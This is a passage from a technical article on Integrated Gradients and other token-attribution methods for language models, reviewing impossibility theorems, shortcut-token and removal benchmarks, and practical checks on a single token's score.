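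Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks, ten for each of eight datasets. IG and SHAP performed close to chance when used to infer how a network behaved near an input. On tabular data, where each feature is a separate quantity such as age or income, simpler methods based only on the network's behavior near the input did better. On images, every method was close to chance.

The tabular results are evidence that the theorem matters in practice, since nobody designed those networks to defeat IG. The image results are weaker evidence against completeness in particular, because methods that aren't complete failed too. None of this measures how well a token score predicts the effect of deleting or replacing a word in a language model.

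### How much a worst case rules out

A rule can give the right answer for 99% of the models in a class and still have worst-case sensitivity and specificity of 0, if each hypothesis includes one model on which the rule always fails. The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every model in a rich class. It doesn't imply that every score is uninformative, or that a rule will perform at chance on the models people train.

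Knowing more about the model can restore a guarantee. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that if a method satisfies completeness, linearity and sensitivity (b), its scores for a smooth function equal the gradient times the change from the baseline, plus a remainder. The remainder depends on the function's curvature and is 0 for a linear model. They also bound the remainder for methods whose scores barely change when the function barely changes.

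IG scores can be much larger than any change in the function's output. For example, the output of 0.01 sin(100(x₁ − x₂)) always stays between −0.01 and 0.01. With input (1, 1) and a baseline of zeros, the IG scores are 1 and −1, because the gradient is (1, −1) at every point on the straight path from the baseline to the input.

A direct calculation gives IG a similar guarantee. If the gradient can't change by more than M per unit of distance, its average along the path differs from its value at the input by at most M/2 times the length of the path. With one feature, a baseline of 0, an input of 1 and M = 0.5, a score of 1 means the slope at the input is between 0.75 and 1.25. The line satisfies the limit on the gradient's change, but the peak doesn't for any M, because its slope jumps from 4 to −2.

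IG can also do well on other kinds of questions, such as which parts of the input a model uses. In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) built 14 networks that each detect a particular arrangement of atoms in a molecule. They set the weights by hand, so they knew which atoms each network relied on. An atom, like a token, enters the network as a group of numbers. An atom whose numbers are all 0 has no effect on the rest of the molecule, so the zero baseline represents its absence.

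They built two versions of each network with different final steps, and both versions classified millions of molecules without error. With one final step, IG ranked all the relevant atoms above all the others in every test molecule for 11 of the 14 networks. With the other, which takes a maximum over atoms, it did so for only one. IG's performance depended on the final step, even though both versions detected the same arrangements.

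Some of the remaining failures came from the path. In one molecule, IG gave a carbon atom outside the arrangement a higher score than some of the atoms in it. Scaling that carbon from 0 to its real values, with the rest of the molecule intact, never changed the output. But IG scales all the atoms together, and at one point on the path the partly scaled input brought the network close to its decision threshold, where the carbon did affect the output.

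Matuszek and colleagues then added redundant calculations to one network. Its predictions on real molecules stayed the same, but IG now spread the scores over irrelevant atoms. They caution that hand-built networks can show that a failure is possible and why it happens, but not how common it is in trained networks.

### What carries over to tokens

Unlike the features in the theorem, a token is a group of embedding dimensions, and its alternatives are other tokens, not slightly larger or smaller values. The grouping makes little difference, because *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* extends the results to groups of features, and the same reasoning works for summed token scores in models that are additive across tokens.

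Because words are discrete, the question becomes how a model's output would change if another word replaced this one, rather than how it would change if a feature rose slightly. For example, two models might each estimate the probability that the one-word review "dull" is negative.

| Input | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "dull" | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| "slow" | 0.95 | 0.2 |

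Integrated Gradients gives "dull" a score of 0.8 in both models. Replacing it with "slow" makes the predicted sentiment slightly more negative in A but positive in B. The score can't distinguish the models because the embedding of "slow" is neither the input nor the baseline. The gradient may not help either, because it is only guaranteed to predict the effect of sufficiently small changes, and even the nearest word in the vocabulary may be too far away.

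The theorem doesn't cover removing a token, because removal moves the token to the baseline, which the first assumption excludes. Additive models like those in the proof can't be used to extend the result to removal, because their IG scores predict its effect perfectly. But the earlier AND and OR models have the same IG scores and different removal effects. If the class of models includes both, the earlier reasoning shows that no rule based on IG scores alone can beat guessing in the worst case at telling whether removing a token matters. The same is true of the Shapley value, which gives these models the same scores as IG.

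Whether transformers can represent the separate functions used in the theorem's proof is less clear. In *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) proved that a single-layer transformer with no information about tokens' positions can't add up a weight for each token, except in trivial cases. Attention takes a weighted average, and averaging identical vectors gives the same vector however many there are. If "great" has a weight of 1, an additive model outputs 1, 2 and 3 for one, two and three copies of the word, but this transformer gives the same output each time. In experiments, Leemann and colleagues found the same mismatch in practical models with position information.

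This result doesn't exempt transformers from the problem. The proof compares texts of different lengths, whereas IG keeps the length fixed, so a transformer might still treat tokens separately within texts of one length. The AND and OR argument also doesn't require additive models. If anything, the result makes single token scores less attractive, because if a model can't be additive, removing a token can't always just subtract its score. Leemann and colleagues propose describing each token by two numbers instead, one for its effect alone and one for its weight alongside other tokens.

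### Later results and misreadings

Some later papers describe the theorem as stronger than it is. Sarpong and Commey report it as a proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, report that completeness and linearity can't coexist, but IG and the Shapley value each satisfy both. The theorem rules out using these two properties as a guarantee that the scores reveal a model's behaviour near the input.

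Caraker and colleagues also prove an impossibility theorem, but they use "complete" to mean that a ranking places one feature above the other in every pair. A footnote distinguishes this from scores that add up. They consider strongly correlated features, such as a borrower's income and debt-to-income ratio. Retraining a model with a different random seed can reverse which of the two it relies on more. A fixed ranking must then be wrong about one of the two models, unless it ranks the two features as tied. They propose averaging the importance scores of many trained models and accepting ties.

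That result concerns the overall importance of features across several models, while IG explains one output of one model. The result applies equally to scores that don't add up. IG's scores can also add up without being complete in the sense that result uses, as happens with AND, where the two tokens tie.

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) considers someone who knows only that a model belongs to some class of functions and sees one of its outputs. An explanation is informative if the set of functions that remain possible after seeing it is less able to fit random labels. The paper proves that the plain gradient is not informative when the model could be any differentiable function with outputs between −1 and 1. This is because any such function can be altered in a tiny region around the input to give it the required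 gradient without changing its values at the other data points.

This fits the gradient's success in Bilodeau and colleagues' setting, where the change can be as small as necessary. Günther and colleagues ask what can be learned from the gradient about the function elsewhere. The gradient becomes informative if the developer can guarantee that slopes are limited in size and don't change too quickly. They prove similar results for SHAP, which is informative for decision trees of limited depth but not when depth is unrestricted.

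For the class of all differentiable functions, IG with a single fixed baseline is no more informative than the gradient. Günther and colleagues suggest that IG might behave differently because its path covers more of the input space, but their argument about the gradient extends to IG. With two or more features, the path is a line with no area or volume, so randomly drawn data points almost never fall on it. We can take another differentiable function and change it to match the model in a very thin tube around the line, without changing its values at the data points. The changed function and the model then have the same IG scores.

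One response has been to abandon the axioms. *Prospector Heads* (2024) presents a token attribution method that doesn't require a text's scores to sum to the model's prediction, and cites the impossibility theorem as a main motivation. But dropping completeness isn't enough to solve the problem, because doubling every IG score would do that without adding any information. An alternative has to provide information about the model that IG's scores leave out.

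### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what you want to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. For the rejected loan applicant, this means increasing the savings by a realistic amount and checking the new rating. For the one-word review, it means replacing "dull" with "slow". Answering either question takes only two runs of the model.

Questions about many alternatives take more runs. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether any word in a list of substitutes would change a classifier's answer. If 5% of them would, testing 60 chosen at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only one in 10,000 would, the same test would almost certainly find none. For a single position, the analyst could test the whole vocabulary and be certain, but two positions with a vocabulary of 50,000 give 2.5 billion combinations.

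Direct queries also have limits, since any fixed number of them can miss a sufficiently narrow peak in the model's output. But each query establishes how the output responds to the change tested. IG scores could still help to choose which words to test first, if they identify influential words more often than random selection would.

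## How do token scores fare in experiments?

In experiments, removing the words with the highest IG scores usually changes the model's output more than removing random words, so the scores are usually a useful guide to which words to test first. The size of the difference depends heavily on the model, the baseline and how the experimenter removes words. On some language models, IG has done no better than chance.

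### What the tests measure

In most experiments, researchers remove tokens and observe the model's output. *Comprehensiveness* is the drop in the model's confidence when they remove the top-scoring tokens, and a large drop supports the scores. *Sufficiency* is the drop when they remove all the other tokens instead, and a small drop supports the scores. Suppose a model gives "the film was dull" a 0.9 probability of being negative, and "dull" has the top score. If the probability falls to 0.4 without "dull", comprehensiveness is 0.5. If the probability is 0.85 with only "dull" left, sufficiency is 0.05.

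Both results depend on how many tokens the experimenter removes, so many studies try several amounts and combine the results. One such summary is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. Liu and colleagues compute it by removing the top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens and recording the change in the correct token's log probability each time. They join the three changes with straight lines and take the area, where a more negative number is better. If the changes are −1, −2 and −4, the area is 0.05 × (−1.5) + 0.10 × (−3) = −0.375.

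These tests use only the order of the scores. If one method gives "dull" 0.8 and another gives it 0.3, both methods get the same result if they rank the words the same way. *Infidelity*, which Sarpong and Commey describe in their survey, also tests the size of the scores. It is the average squared difference between the change in output that the scores predict and the change that occurs.

In the AND model x₁x₂, IG's scores of 1/2 imply a drop of 1/2 for removing either token and 1 for removing both. The actual drop is 1 in all three cases. If the three removals count equally, IG's infidelity is (1/4 + 1/4 + 0)/3 = 1/6. The lowest possible infidelity is 1/9, with scores of 2/3 each. For the OR model, the scores with the lowest infidelity are 1/3 each. Unlike IG's scores, these scores distinguish the two models, but they add up to 4/3 for AND and 2/3 for OR instead of 1. Checking completeness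 can't replace such tests, since every complete method passes by construction, as Sarpong and Commey point out.

The result of a removal test also depends on the model. In the OR model, removing one token changes nothing, however well a method ranked the tokens. A result therefore means little unless it is compared with the results of other methods, and of random choice, on the same model and texts.

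### Shortcuts planted in the training data

Removal tests are run without knowing which tokens the model actually relies on. In a study first posted in 2021, Bastings and colleagues addressed this by training models to rely on tokens they had chosen. They were responding to cases where methods disagreed about the same prediction. In one film review, "eastwood" had the highest score by the length of the gradient, the lowest by gradient times input, and a middling score by IG. A developer who suspected that the model relied on famous names couldn't have told which score to trust.

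Their procedure has four steps:

1. Copy some texts from a real dataset, insert new tokens such as "#0" and "#1" at random positions, and set each label by a fixed rule. These copies make the dataset 20% larger.
2. Train a model on the original texts and the copies together.
3. Check that the model learned the rule, using new texts that all contain the shortcut. The models in the study got at least 99.7% of these right, while models trained only on the original data got 50%.
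4. Score the tokens and count how many of the top k belong to the shortcut, where k is the number of tokens in it. The share is called precision.

They used three rules. In the first, a single token determines the label. In the second, that token affects the label only if another special token is also present. In the third, "#0" and "#1" both appear, and whichever comes first determines the label. For the two-token rules, they put one of the tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that its presence alone wouldn't hint at the label.

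They applied each rule to film reviews from SST2 and IMDB and to Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or not. The table gives the lowest and highest precision over the nine combinations, for BERT and for an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text one token at a time. Here, IG is used to explain the logit. LIME, the last method, masks random tokens and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs.

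| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| IG, zero baseline | 0.29 to 0.59 | 0.67 to 1.00 |
| IG, mask baseline (unknown-word vector for the LSTM) | 0.47 to 0.99 | 0.71 to 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 to 0.59 | 0.35 to 1.00 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.87 to 1.00 | 0.37 to 1.00 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.34 to 0.46 | 0.20 to 0.60 |
| LIME, 3,000 masked texts | 0.59 to 1.00 | 0.66 to 1.00 |

On BERT, the L2 norm of the plain gradient found the shortcut almost every time, and IG often missed it. On the LSTM, IG did far better and the gradient norm was unreliable. No method in the table was best on both networks.

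The choice of baseline made a large difference on BERT. For the single-token shortcut in IMDB reviews, precision was 0.28 with a padding baseline, 0.59 with a zero baseline and 0.99 with a mask baseline. Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 left almost every result the same, so a more accurate integral didn't move the shortcut higher in the ranking.

With the zero baseline, IG had exactly the same precision on BERT as gradient times input in all nine combinations, whether F was the logit or the probability. We would expect this if BERT's normalisation keeps the output nearly constant along most of the path. Bastings and colleagues didn't test that explanation, but concluded that one step from the zero baseline was as good as 1,000.

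IG differs from the gradient norm both in using a path and in how it combines a token's dimensions. The gradient succeeded on BERT only when its dimensions were combined with a norm, and failed with the mean. IG's token scores were sums, in which positive and negative dimension scores can cancel. The study didn't include a norm of IG scores, so it doesn't show how much of IG's failure on BERT came from the path and how much from the summing.

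Signed scores may also have hurt IG on the two-token rules. The answer key counts both tokens, but a token can be essential to a prediction and still score near or below 0, like "bad" in the earlier "not bad" example. A norm can't be negative, so it avoids this problem. This explanation doesn't apply to the single-token rule, where IG with a zero baseline found the shortcut in only 29% of SST2 texts.

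Methods that did well on an easy shortcut didn't always do well on a harder one. On the LSTM, gradient times input had a precision of 1.00 in IMDB reviews when the shortcut was a single token, but 0.35 when it needed a second token. The results come from one training run per setting, so small differences between methods may not be reliable.

### Removal tests on newer language models

BERT and the LSTM were classifiers, whereas Liu and colleagues tested six models that generate text, using 1,000 passages for each of two tasks. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a story passage, which usually requires the whole passage. In the other task, it predicts the last word of an English translation from German. Liu and colleagues replaced the top-scoring tokens with zero vectors and calculated the AOPC.

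| Model | LAMBADA: random | LAMBADA: gradient times input | LAMBADA: IG | Translation: random | Translation: gradient times input | Translation: IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.26 | −1.28 | −1.19 | −0.30 | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.23 | −1.12 | −0.69 | −0.19 | −0.77 | −0.61 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −0.35 | −1.72 | −1.71 | −0.25 | −1.35 | −1.36 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −0.29 | −1.39 | −1.39 | −0.20 | −1.11 | −1.12 |
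| Gemma 3 1B | −0.42 | −1.56 | −0.69 | −0.41 | −1.36 | −0.87 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.29 | −1.70 | −1.50 | −0.18 | −1.17 | −1.34 |

IG beat random choice everywhere, so its scores contained information about which tokens mattered. But it was clearly better than gradient times input in only one of the twelve comparisons, translation with Gemma 3 4B, where it also beat every other method in the study. In the other eleven, it was level with gradient times input or behind it, although it took 20 gradient calculations instead of one.

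The benchmark used a zero baseline, 20 steps and the L2 norm of each token's dimension scores, so its token scores don't add up to F(x) − F(x'). The results apply to a common way of using IG, but not to summed token scores, which satisfy completeness and might have done better or worse.

In addition, IG explained the correct token's logit, but the test measured its log probability. The OLMoE experiment described earlier found only moderate agreement between IG rankings for those two outputs. Gradient times input had the same mismatch, though, so this can't explain why IG did worse.

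The best results mostly came from two methods that Liu and colleagues introduced, Fisher Scope and Temperature Scope. Both take the length of a gradient at the real input. Fisher Scope replaces the correct token's logit with the change in the model's final vector that would most alter the whole distribution over next tokens, and Temperature Scope replaces it with a measure of the model's confidence. The better of the two significantly beat the best older method in ten of the twelve comparisons. Neither method's scores add up to a difference in output.

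The older methods rank differently on another benchmark. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on completing factual statements (Known 1000), answering questions about a paragraph (SQuAD) and judging film reviews (IMDb). They replaced tokens with zeros and tracked the probability of the correct next token. *Disruption* summarises that probability as the top-scoring tokens are removed, and *recovery* summarises it when only the top-scoring tokens remain. The table gives recovery minus disruption, so higher is better.

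| Method | Known 1000 | SQuAD | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Gradient | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Gradient times input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| IG | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Attention weights, last layer | 19.57 | 60.08 | 11.89 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

Here IG was well ahead of the other gradient methods on all three tasks, and close to the attention weights on two of them. Its standing varied between models. On Known 1000, it scored 28.42 with Mistral 7B, second only to the new method's 36.07, but 9.10 with Qwen2.5 32B, slightly below random choice at 9.79. On SQuAD with Qwen3 4B, it scored 8.60, compared with 1.11 for random choice and 81.93 for the new method.

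The two benchmarks use different models, tasks and measures, so comparing them can't explain why IG did better than gradient times input on Llama 3.1 8B and worse on Llama 3.2 3B. In two tasks, Jantsch and colleagues also removed tokens only from the supporting paragraph or the review, leaving the rest of the prompt, including the instructions, intact.

Their own method starts from the vector that represents the correct token at the model's output and passes it back through the layers, using a linear approximation of each layer. A token's score is the dot product of the resulting vector with the token's embedding. Their approximation of attention breaks completeness, which they accepted to get more stable scores. Although this method was the most successful in these tests, its scores were far from adding up to the target logit. On 200 factual statements, the average gap between the summed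 scores and the logit was 0.73 on a normalised scale, compared with 1.01 for gradient times input.

### The effect of what replaces a token

Removal tests on text share a weakness with those on images. The model may be reacting to how unusual the altered input is, for example when a zero vector appears in the middle of a sentence.

Liu and colleagues checked their results by repeating the whole benchmark with the same token scores, changing only the replacement from zeros to padding embeddings.

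| Model and task | Replacement | Random | Gradient times input | IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, translation | Zeros | −0.18 | −1.17 | −1.34 |
| | Padding | −0.14 | −0.43 | −0.42 |
| Gemma 3 1B, LAMBADA | Zeros | −0.42 | −1.56 | −0.69 |
| | Padding | −0.63 | −0.80 | −0.81 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, LAMBADA | Zeros | −0.23 | −1.12 | −0.69 |
| | Padding | −0.34 | −1.32 | −0.77 |

IG's one clear win and its largest defeat both disappeared. On both Gemma models, the differences between the two methods came from how the models respond to zeros. IG stayed far behind on Llama 3.2 3B, which makes that result more convincing.

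One remedy is to train a model on the altered texts so that they are familiar to it. In RemOve And Retrain, which Sarpong and Commey consider one of the more defensible tests, the experimenter masks the top-scoring features throughout the dataset and trains a new model on what is left. If the new model is much less accurate than one trained after random masking, the top-scoring features contained useful information.

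Each point on the curve then requires a full training run. The new model can also learn to use clues that the original model didn't use. If a review contains both "dull" and "boring" and the original relied only on "dull", masking "dull" might barely reduce the new model's accuracy, even though the score for "dull" was right. The test measures how much information about the label remains in the data, which isn't quite what the original model used. Training a single model on texts with varying numbers of masks, as in the RoBERTa experiment described earlier, avoids repeated training but still requires a model prepared for the test.

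### Unequal amounts of text

Another fix is a soft erasure test, which makes removal gradual by keeping each token with a probability equal to its score. A token that scores 0.9, for example, is kept 90% of the time. The scores must first be converted to values between 0 and 1, so IG scores lose their signs and no longer add up to the change in the model's output.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in this design. A method that gives higher scores overall keeps more of the text, which brings the output closer to the original even if the method ranks tokens poorly. On IMDb reviews with Llama 3.1 8B, random scores kept 80 words on average and IG scores kept 18. Random scores then beat IG on sufficiency, 0.132 to 0.089 (higher is better).

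They fixed this by raising each method's scores to a power, chosen so that every method keeps the same share of the text on average. For example, scores of 0.64 and 0.36 keep half of a two-token text. Their square roots, 0.8 and 0.6, keep 70% of it and leave the tokens' ranking unchanged. Huang and Chan repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and take the area under the resulting curve.

With equal amounts of text, IG beat random scores on average sufficiency for both Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, by 0.504 to 0.427 on one model and 0.458 to 0.365 on the other. On comprehensiveness, IG led by 0.864 to 0.779 on one model and tied at 0.499 on the other, but random scores did slightly better on SST2 with both. The study used 16 steps for IG.

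Most methods beat random scores only when the chosen share was above half. Huang and Chan don't determine whether this is because the models need a lot of context to do the tasks at all or because the methods misorder the most important tokens. Their repair also doesn't address unfamiliar inputs, since it still replaces whole embeddings with zeros.

### Replacing tokens with fluent text

To address the problem of unnatural text, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, used a second language model as an editor to write natural text. They mask the 10% of tokens with the highest scores and ask the editor to fill the gaps so that the text fits a different label. If the first model's answer doesn't change, they mask another 10%, up to half of the text. An attribution method does well if the editor needs to change few tokens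 to change the answer.

They tested this on versions of Gemma 2B fine-tuned for each task and on a general instruction-following version. To see whether the altered texts were unusual, they measured the probability each model assigned to them, and counted a text as off-distribution if it was less probable than 99% of the original texts. The table shows the results for SST2 when they selected tokens by the gradient's L1 norm (the sum of its absolute values).

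| What happens to the selected tokens | Off-distribution for the fine-tuned model | Off-distribution for the instruction-following model |
|---|---|---|
| An editor rewrites them (three editors) | 0.4% to 1.1% | 1.4% to 8.3% |
| Deletion | 0.3% | 19.9% |
| The model can't attend to them | 0.1% | 80.9% |
| A mask token replaces them | 0.0% | 94.8% |
| An unknown-word token replaces them | 0.6% | 97.5% |

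For the instruction-following model, almost every text with masks or unknown words was abnormal. The ranking of attribution methods on that model also depended on the type of replacement, but the three editors produced similar rankings. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh take the low numbers for the fine-tuned model as evidence that it is less sensitive to altered text. Fine-tuning for classification may instead have left the model bad at distinguishing normal from abnormal text, in which case the low numbers would be weak evidence of whether the alterations affected its answers.

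IG did poorly in the editing test. On SST2 with the fine-tuned model, 43.7% to 45.8% of the tokens had to be masked to change the answer when IG chose them, depending on the editor, compared with 44.3% to 46.0% for random choice and 32.2% to 34.8% for the gradient's L1 norm. Texts whose answer never changed count as 50%. On IMDB with the instruction-following model, IG was slightly better than random choice, at 43.2% to 44.0% compared with 45.4% to 46.1%.

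This was a weak version of IG, however, with a zero baseline and only five steps instead of the usual 20 to 300. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also wanted to explain why the model preferred one label to another. Because IG is linear, subtracting one label's scores from the other's gives the scores for the difference between their outputs. But they divided each set of scores by its norm before subtracting, so the results no longer add up to that difference, and the ranking of tokens can change too.

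Replacing a word with a fluent alternative also tests something different from removing it. In "the film was dull", an editor could reverse the meaning by changing "was" to "wasn't". This shows that a different word there could change the model's answer, but not that "was" contributed much to the original answer. The editing test therefore favors methods that find good places to edit, which may not be the words the model relied on. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge a further risk, that an editor may succeed by exploiting a quirk of the model it is trying to influence.

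### Comparing results across studies

In these experiments, "Integrated Gradients" refers to several different calculations. Bastings and colleagues summed the dimension scores and tried several baselines with at least 100 steps. Liu and colleagues used 20 steps from a zero baseline and took norms, while Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used five steps and subtracted rescaled scores. A poor result for one version is only weak evidence against the others.

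The tests often give conflicting results. Sarpong and Commey cite research in which several popular measures of faithfulness correlated only weakly, and the best method on one measure was often the worst on another. They recommend using several measures and reporting where they conflict. They also propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attribution scores, so that readers can see the assumptions behind the scores. For IG, these assumptions include the baseline and the path. Based on the experiments above, the choice of output, the number of steps and the way of combining dimensions also seem worth reporting.

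These averages can help someone choose a method, but they can't show whether a particular score is right, because a method that usually finds the important words can still be wrong about a given word.

### Checking a single token's score

Suppose IG gives "charles" the highest score in a question, and an analyst wants to know whether the word made the model predict a yes/no answer. Four checks, done in this order, would test the claim with modest effort.

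1. *Measure the completeness gap.* Compare the sum of all the scores, before taking any norms or absolute values, with F(x) − F(x'). If they differ by more than about 5%, add steps. Then double the number of steps and see whether the score for "charles" itself stays the same.
2. *Try a second baseline.* Repeat the calculation with, for example, padding instead of zeros, and record the model's output at each baseline. The scores needn't match, but if "charles" falls from first place to tenth, its importance depends on the comparison, and any claim about it has to name the baseline.
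3. *Replace the word with plausible alternatives.* Run the model with perhaps ten other words that fit the sentence, such as "george" and "maria". A language model can suggest them, but it shouldn't see the label or try to change the answer. Report the range of the results as well as the average.
4. *Replace it together with other words.* Change "charles" and a second word separately, then both at once. This can reveal a backup that hides the effect of changing one word.

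The third check can change how we interpret a high score, even when the score is accurate. If every other name gives the same prediction, the model may be responding to the presence of a name rather than to "charles" in particular. Deleting the word would not reveal this, because it removes both the presence of a name and the particular choice of name.

In this invented example, the second word is "did" at the start of the question, and the replacements are "george" and "where".

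| Question contains | Probability of a yes/no answer | Drop from the original |
|---|---|---|
| "did" and "charles" | 0.80 | |
| "did" and "george" | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| "where" and "charles" | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| "where" and "george" | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Replacing either word alone lowers the probability by at most 0.10, but replacing both lowers it by 0.60, four times the sum of the separate drops. The joint effect is 0.80 − 0.75 − 0.70 + 0.20 = −0.45, and its negative sign means that either word can largely make up for the absence of the other, as in the OR model. Here "charles" would be a trigger for yes/no answers, since the model still gives them a probability of 0.70 when the question starts with "where", but an analyst who stopped at the third check would have dismissed it.

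For a 50-token question, pairing "charles" with every other token takes 49 double replacements, plus 49 single ones for comparison. Using ten alternatives for each word would raise the double replacements to 4,900. A more practical approach is to start with the words most likely to interact with "charles", such as negations, repetitions and other high-scoring tokens. If a text states a fact three times, replacing two copies at a time will miss its effect, so the analyst has to replace all three together.
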